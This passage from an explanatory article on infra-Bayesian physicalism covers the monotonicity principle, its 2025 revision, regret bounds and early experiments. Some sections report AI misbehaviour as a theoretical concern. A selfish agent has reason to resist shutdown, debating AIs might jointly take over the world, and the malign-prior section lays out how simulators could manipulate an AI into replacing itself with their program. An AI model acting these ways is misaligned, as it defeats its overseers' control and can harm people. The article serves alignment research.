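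This shows only that the boundary is vague, not that there is nothing to count, since people count plenty of things with vague boundaries. But anyone who wants copies to matter still has to explain the thick wires.

Copies can still matter as evidence. If three red rooms each left a separate noisy trace with the probabilities in the table, the two outputs would be easier to tell apart, and the probability that the program runs would be at least 0.79 instead of 0.6. Once the agent is certain that the program runs, further copies add nothing. This does not apply to copies that see different things, because a universe can run the agent's code on both a red room and a green room.

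The agent's goals also have to be about computations. Kosoy and Appel give it a loss function instead of a utility function, so it chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The loss depends only on which programs run and what they return. A selfish agent might want the universe to run its own code with the input "I'm taking a nice bath and eating some really tasty food". A kinder one might want the same for programs that represent other people.

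Filan asked how such an agent could want paperclips. Kosoy said that if the loss depended directly on physical states, the agent would need bridge rules again, this time to translate quarks into paperclips. So the designer has to choose a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. The agent is then made to value computations that simulate that model with a lot of paperclips in it, so it values simulated paperclips as much as real ones.

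He then asked whether the agent could have a preference between a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical world and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy said it couldn't, because it doesn't care how the universe implements a computation. For the same reason, it can't want chairs if physics is classical and sofas if physics is quantum.

She granted that people might find this objectionable, but said it could also be liberating, since it removes the puzzle of what makes a simulation less real than the original. Even if we are a simulation running inside quantum strings, she didn't think that should change how much anyone likes trees or happy people. This view is called computationalism, and the theory depends on it so heavily that "physicalism" is a rather misleading name. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism".

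### Memories the agent can't trust

To choose a policy, the agent considers what would happen if its code returned the actions the policy prescribes. The simplest version, which is close to UDT, counts every run of the code in the universe. But someone could start the code with made-up memories. An agent that had to take those runs into account could never be sure that anything it remembered had happened, so it couldn't learn from experience.

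Kosoy answers that the agent takes responsibility only for continuous histories. A history is continuous if the universe also ran the agent at every earlier stage, and if the agent's code would have chosen the actions in its memory. Suppose someone starts a simulation of the agent with a memory of having lifted its left hand in a red room. If the universe never ran the agent in the red room, or if the agent would have lifted its right hand there, it treats whatever the simulation does next as an event outside its control.

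Filan asked whether sleep or a general anesthetic would break the chain. Kosoy said they wouldn't, because the continuity is logical, not physical. If the sequence of observations and actions picks up where it left off, the gap doesn't matter. Similarly, the agent is responsible only for histories in which the external computer it runs experiments on has returned correct results.

The restriction is sensible, but Kosoy and Appel chose it to make learning possible and called their exact definition tentative. Their only supporting result at publication was that a policy's score doesn't depend on what the policy would do in histories it could never produce.

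### The monotonicity principle

Another restriction on a physicalist agent's goals is that the agent can want a program to run or be indifferent, but it can never prefer that a program not run. Kosoy and Appel named this the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy called it "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

Filan asked Kosoy to consider two programs, one that is "a happy dude living a fun life" and another that is an unfortunate person who wishes they didn't exist. Under the principle, the agent can't object to either one running. This is stricter than Filan's reading, which was that the agent must want both to run or want neither to run.

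The reason is the range from 0.6 to 1 in the red-room example. Suppose the program is a person suffering, and the agent's loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. In the worst case, the program is certain to run and the expected loss is 1. The agent could try to prevent the suffering by changing the world so that states A and B no longer depend on the program's output. That would lower the bottom of the range from 0.6 to 0, but the top would still be 1. The worst-case loss wouldn't change, so the agent would have no reason to act.

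Now suppose the program is a happy person, and the loss is 1 if it doesn't run. In the worst case, the program has a 0.6 chance of running, so the expected loss is 0.4. If the agent made the same change to the world, the expected loss would rise to 1. So the agent has a reason to protect the happy person but no reason to spare the suffering one.

The top of the range stays at 1 because a physicalist agent can never be certain that it has the most detailed description of the world. One can describe the universe in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and each finer description may reveal programs that the coarser one left out. As Kosoy put it, there might be "sub-quantum-field thingys" that encode a great many suffering people.

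In a discussion of the original post, she illustrated what the principle allows with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. The agent may prefer either color, but having both experiences must be at least as good as having only one, and having neither must be the worst outcome.

On a larger scale, this means that the destruction of everything is the worst thing that can happen, and that creating another, separate world can never be bad. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is its own death, so it has a reason to resist being shut down.

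The principle also undermines some AI safety proposals, such as debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a judge and each is supposed to want the other to lose. Two physicalist agents can't have exactly opposite goals unless both are indifferent to everything. Kosoy later warned that the debaters would do better to take over the world together and then run each debater's code with the input "I won the debate".

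Most people think some lives are worse than no life at all. About a year after the original post, Kosoy wrote that the principle's conflict with this preference was the strongest objection to the theory, and that every solution she knew of required accepting something strange. She and Appel had suggested several solutions, and thought the most likely was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since our ancestors had no need to be. Kosoy later sketched an AI that treats its user as a privileged observer and can regard some of the user's experiences as bad, but this brings back bridge rules for the user. She and Appel had also suggested that people who prefer death to suffering are really betting on some kind of afterlife. They thought the least likely possibility was that the principle is simply correct.

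They also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. An AI that learned a person's values and then applied the principle would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and an even worse future, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone terribly wrong. The AI might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, although it would usually have no incentive to.

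David Matolcsi strongly disagreed. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, he argued that the problem extends beyond physicalism. He needed one extra assumption, that each further identical copy of an experience matters less than the one before, and he defended it with the same examples of double-checked computations and wider wires.

Matolcsi then offered the agent a deal. If it creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about anything it hasn't observed, such as the insides of quarks, so it assumes that quarks already contain countless copies of this torture and that one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't assume that quarks also contain the ice cream, because that would be good news, so it counts the ice cream as a gain and accepts the deal.

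Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows for anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism does allow this, because hypotheses then behave well when the agent moves to a finer description of the world. She suspected that learning requires this good behavior but wasn't sure. The problem therefore doesn't apply to infra-Bayesianism in general, but an agent following physicalism as it then stood would still take the deal.

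### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. Ogren wrote the post and credits Kosoy, his wife, with all the mathematics. He calls the original the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform.

The new version starts from the same set of possibilities but keeps only those that leave as many outputs as possible unsettled. In effect, it assumes a program isn't running unless the hypothesis gives a reason it must be. It then adds back whatever results from swapping unsettled outputs, so the agent still can't be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs the program. The last step adds whatever is needed to make the set closed and convex.

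In the red-room example, the most that can be unsettled is 0.4, so the chance that the program runs is now exactly 0.6:

| | Original transform | Revised transform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the program runs | 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Worst-case loss if the agent wants it to run | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worst-case loss if the agent wants it not to run | 1 | 0.6 |

The agent now has a reason to prevent suffering, because changing the world so that A and B no longer depend on the output lowers the last figure from 0.6 to zero.

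The drawback of the revised transform is that the agent can be confidently wrong about what is running. Suppose it uses a coarser description that doesn't distinguish state A from state B. The universe then looks the same whichever hand it lifts. Under the original transform, the coarser description puts the chance that the program runs anywhere from 0 to 1, and the finer description narrows this to between 0.6 and 1. Under the revised transform, the coarser description makes the agent certain that the program isn't running, but the finer description raises the chance from 0 to 0.6.

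Ogren gives an even simpler case, with one program, two possible outputs and one physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then adopts a narrower hypothesis that fixes the output, it concludes that the program is running. Narrowing a hypothesis should only rule out possibilities, but here it adds one that the agent had ruled out.

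In 2021, Kosoy and Appel had already mentioned keeping only the maximal possibilities as a "cheap way to escape monotonicity", but they set it aside because they expected it to interfere with learning. The 2025 version adds the step that swaps outputs, and its hypotheses are mathematically better behaved in some respects. For example, the agent can mix any finite number of them, or take what they have in common, and the result is still a valid hypothesis. Ogren considers this weak evidence that the definition is a natural one. The new version doesn't resolve the worry about learning, and he names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap.

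Kosoy thinks part of the old principle will survive in any such theory. An agent can learn that a program is running by finding its effects, but it can never confidently learn that a program isn't running anywhere. This limits what anyone can guarantee about an agent that wants to prevent a program from running.

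## The proofs Kosoy hoped for and the learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy told AXRP in 2022 that the goal of her research is "causing AI not to kill everyone". She starts from something confusing about AI, such as how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, and looks for the simplest nontrivial mathematical model of the problem. She makes the strongest simplifying assumptions she can think of, then tries to prove something that doesn't follow immediately from the definitions. If she succeeds, she can start removing assumptions. If her conclusions make no sense for the original problem, she changes the model.

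Infra-Bayesianism and physicalism are parts of a larger program that Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda. She first described it in 2018 and published a status report in 2023, after Filan and others had reviewed a draft. The aim is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Her starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which combines the Solomonoff prior with maximizing expected utility. The agenda is organized around what is wrong with AIXI:

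- No computer can run it.
- It has no guarantee of doing well in any particular environment, especially one that matches none of its hypotheses.
- It can only value what it observes.
- It describes the world from its own point of view.
- It doesn't explain how to recognize other agents or work out what they want.

Infra-Bayesianism addresses the second problem and physicalism the fourth.

Kosoy argues that any gap in our understanding of agency matters for safety. If an AI lacks the ability we don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If it has the ability, it is probably misaligned, because we don't know how or why it has it. The second claim is more doubtful, since engineers often control things they can't fully explain, but Kosoy thinks alignment is too small a target to hit that way. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a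 solution, but much less sure that the solution would arrive in time.

The status report also outlines an alignment method based on physicalism, called Physicalist Superimitation (since renamed Computational Superimitation). It has four steps:

1. The AI works out which programs the universe is running.
2. It looks for agents among them. A program counts as strongly agentic if it pursues some goal that is simple to describe, but even the shortest program that does equally well is long.
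3. It identifies its user as the agent with which it has a short, tight causal loop when it first starts running, because each can see what the other does.
4. It infers the user's goals and pursues them more capably than the user could.

The AI imitates the user only as they were before it had any influence on them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. The proposal informally specifies what the AI should optimize but gives no algorithm for doing it. It also requires the AI's beliefs to be close to the user's, because an AI with the right goals could still do terrible things if it believed something bizarre.

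### The malign prior

At the end of the second interview, Filan asked what he should have asked but hadn't. Kosoy chose an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which says that an AI with a simplicity prior could come to believe it is in a simulation. She admitted that it sounds absurd, but found it more convincing the more she thought about it. It goes like this:

1. A Cartesian AI's prior heavily penalizes the ordinary account of the world, because of the complex bridge rules it needs.
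2. Some other universe with fairly simple laws contains intelligent beings who want to take over ours. They know we are building a powerful AI.
3. They simulate that AI seeing what it would see here, and write the output to something simple in their own physics, such as their version of electron spins.
4. The AI can now explain its observations by "I am reading those spins", which needs much simpler bridge rules. If this makes the whole hypothesis 100 bits shorter, the odds shift towards it by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.
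5. The simulators match everything the AI has seen so far, then control what it expects next. They might have it predict something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different program, and something horrible if it doesn't.
6. The AI replaces itself. The prediction then turns out to be false, but the new program already works for the simulators.

Filan suggested a variation in which the AI expects a disaster if it departs from a certain policy, so it never does and never learns that the threat was empty. Kosoy agreed that this makes the problem worse for an AI that acts. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, because the simulators can choose a forecast that leads people to do something irreversible.

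The argument depends on the hundred bits, which is an illustration rather than an estimate. It has to be the number left after subtracting the bits needed to describe the other universe and where to find the output. If that description takes 60 of the 100 bits, the odds still shift toward the simulation by about a trillion to one. But if it takes ten bits more than the simulation saves on bridge rules, the odds are a thousand to one against the simulation. Nobody has done this calculation for a real AI, whose prior would differ from Solomonoff's anyway.

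### Would physicalist agents agree?

A physicalist agent doesn't need bridge rules, so the simulation hypothesis doesn't have the same advantage in simplicity. Kosoy hoped to prove this with a theorem modeled on a result by the economist Robert Aumann, which says that people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree once each knows the other's conclusions.

The theorem doesn't protect a Cartesian AI and its user, even if their priors look identical. Each prior is about its owner's observations, so the two are different. The AI can conclude that it is in a simulation while the user, who has seen much the same evidence, does not.

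Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. In her 2023 argument, she imagines simulators who care only about Alice. Alice watches Bob closely, so the simulators also have to simulate Bob to reproduce what she sees. As a physicalist, Bob doesn't distinguish himself from a simulation of himself, so he gives the simulation hypothesis about as much credence as Alice does.

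One objection is that a crude copy of Bob might be enough to fool Alice. Kosoy replied that it would have to be good enough for Alice not to notice, and that the AI's method of detecting agents could be made to accept crude copies too. A larger limitation is that Alice and Bob could agree about the simulation and both be wrong. For Kosoy's purposes agreement is enough, because she defines an aligned AI as one that pursues the user's goals according to the user's beliefs. But agreement also requires the user to reason like a physicalist, and she wasn't sure that people do.

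Kosoy questioned whether anyone needs to build physicalism in. In what she called Turing reinforcement learning, an agent can run any program on a computer that it treats as part of its environment. This lets it learn mathematical facts by experiment. For example, it can handle a version of counterfactual mugging in which a pseudorandom calculation replaces the coin.

Kosoy and Appel originally argued that AIXI couldn't discover physicalism for itself, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's own source code and AIXI's is infinitely long. But an agent with a computer might be able to run a short version of its own code and define physicalism that way. Kosoy told AXRP that this might remove some of the danger, though she still saw advantages in starting with a physicalist agent. Either way, she thought, researchers would need the theory to understand what the agent had come to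 believe.

### What a regret bound promises

Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that the first paper on infra-Bayesianism would probably prove regret bounds in some basic settings. Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the right hypothesis from the start. Over T rounds it is

regret = T · V* − E(total reward),

where V* is the highest worst-case expected reward per round that any choice guarantees under the true hypothesis. A regret bound is a proof that this number can't exceed some function of T.

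The best rate one can usually hope for is √T. Ignoring constants, that means a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and a regret of 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. If regret grows in proportion to T, the regret per round never shrinks. In the results below, Õ means that the rate leaves out logarithmic factors.

The simplest setting is a bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gave each arm a credal set. In each round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary can choose any distribution from that arm's set.

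In one of her examples, a learner sets the timing of a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. The learner can learn this average without modeling the split. Its regret is Õ(√T), measured against the best timing for the worst possible split.

The algorithm combines pessimism about the adversary with optimism about the hypotheses. Among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm. It then either gets that reward or gathers evidence that narrows the list of hypotheses.

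The theorem requires each credal set to come from linear equations, not inequalities, on the average outcome, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips equal this number". Kosoy found that simple hypotheses defined by inequalities often have poor regret bounds. So if the learner sees only whether a bet paid off, the theorem doesn't cover the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 that she used to introduce credal sets to Filan.

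Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider class of problems. One is reinforcement learning in episodes, with a finite number of states. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret is

Õ(H√(S³AT)).

The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3). They also improved the bandit result, so that regret grows in proportion to the hypothesis class's dimension instead of the dimension's square. Their general upper and lower bounds don't match, but are close enough to determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1.

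The paper also offers a partial answer to Rohin Shah's question about why the theory uses worst cases. Researchers usually compare a learner in an adversarial environment with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In some of these problems, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Comparing the learner with V* avoids this. A learner with low regret still collects more reward when the environment is more favorable, so this comparison doesn't limit it to the worst-case result.

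Both papers leave out irreversible mistakes. Each round or episode starts fresh, so a bad choice in one can't lower what the true hypothesis guarantees in the next. The malign-prior attack needs only one irreversible act, so these bounds offer no protection against it.

### Physicalists, games and quantum mechanics

In 2022, Kosoy and Appel had no loss bounds for physicalist agents, but Kosoy expected to be able to prove simple ones. If an agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, and doing it adds almost nothing to the agent's loss, its total loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a calculation it can run without adding to its loss. The newer bandit and reinforcement-learning bounds are all for Cartesian agents, so they don't fill the gap that Marcus Ogren pointed out in 2025.

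The game-theory results Kosoy hoped for have been proved only for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. She called that case trivial in 2021, because a maximin agent already assumes it is playing against an adversary. The bandit and reinforcement-learning results now give rates for learning such games.

For other games, she believed one could prove that infra-Bayesian agents end up playing only rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it makes sense for a player who believes that the others are rational and that they believe the same of each other. Each agent would then get at least the best payoff it could guarantee against opponents limited to such strategies. Kosoy and a co-author wrote in 2026 that a closely related problem was still open, that of finding a natural class of strategies that contains a good learner for that class.

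Her most surprising proposal was about quantum mechanics, which she considered a good test of physicalism because confusion about what exists according to quantum theory seems closely related to confusion about how observers fit into the world.

Quantum theory uses a formula called the Born rule to give probabilities for the result of any one measurement, but some pairs of quantities can't be measured together. In Kosoy's construction, the universe measures every quantity anyway. Each result follows the Born rule, but the construction leaves complete Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. For example, if a particle's spin is equally likely to be up or down along each of two axes, the construction allows the two results to always match, never match, or match some of the time.

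She believed that the bridge transform then recovers the usual predictions. The worst case for a physicalist agent is the one in which the fewest programs run, as if the universe were "really lazy" and computed only what it had to. Every measurement has a single result, and there is no multiverse.

Filan pointed out that, by a known theorem, a theory like this must give up locality, the principle that influences can't travel faster than light. Kosoy agreed, but thought her version was compatible with special relativity, unlike de Broglie–Bohm, the best-known non-local interpretation.

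At the time this was a sketch, and she was fully confident only in some simple cases. Her explanation also relied on the monotonicity principle, which the 2025 revision removed, so someone would need to check whether the explanation still holds.

### Can a computer run one?

Filan asked whether anyone could ever compute what an infra-Bayesian agent would do, or whether the agent would be like AIXI, elegant but impossible to run. Kosoy said it depends on the prior, as it does for ordinary reinforcement learning. With the Solomonoff prior, the agent's behavior is uncomputable. With a cut-down version of that prior, it is computable but takes an enormous amount of computation, and with very simple hypotheses it can be fast to compute. She said the general question was wide open.

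*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a case in which the answer is yes. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball in some number of dimensions. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome. (A technical condition also keeps the solutions from only just touching the edge of the ball.) The paper's learner runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Its regret is Õ(√T), which no learner can beat by more than logarithmic factors.

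The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and outcome it has learned to expect. It scores each arm by its worst case, but adds a bonus to outcomes far outside the ellipsoid so that they count for less. It plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome strays too far from what it expected, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again, which happens only about log T times. Each stretch of play adds at most about √T to the regret, plus about 1/√T for every round, which gives the √T total.

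The authors' version had regret of T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other problems that have no known ones. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Simplexes are common, because the probabilities of any finite list of outcomes form one. With a simplex, choosing the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also found a case where choosing is easy but learning is hard.

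Some infra-Bayesian learners are computationally efficient, but a general-purpose one would need hypotheses with much more helpful structure. It is also still unknown whether a fast algorithm can achieve √T regret in the 2025 reinforcement-learning setting.

### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles small problems with no changing state. They first gave it a belief with no Knightian uncertainty, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

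Next they gave the agent two arms, one paying off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. It had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents in the test, but those were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

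The agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the other. It took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and both boxes when the predictor was less accurate, which is the best policy. However, the researchers had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test had a trap. One arm paid $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing $1,000. The reported figures fit a 1% chance per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky, while each Bayesian agent assigned a definite probability to this at the start.

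| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster suffered by a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but did no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution added more regret than it prevented. Its median regret of 39.6 means that it typically chose the worse arm on 99 of its 100 pulls. Even a Bayesian that pulled the trapped arm every time in the risky 1% of worlds would add only 9.6 to its average regret.

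Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. This doesn't contradict the √T theorems, because Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with one that knows exactly which world it is in, while Kosoy compares it with what the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy's usual remedy for too much pessimism is to include in the prior a separate hypothesis that the world is safe. The agent in this experiment had no such hypothesis, so it could never learn to be less cautious.
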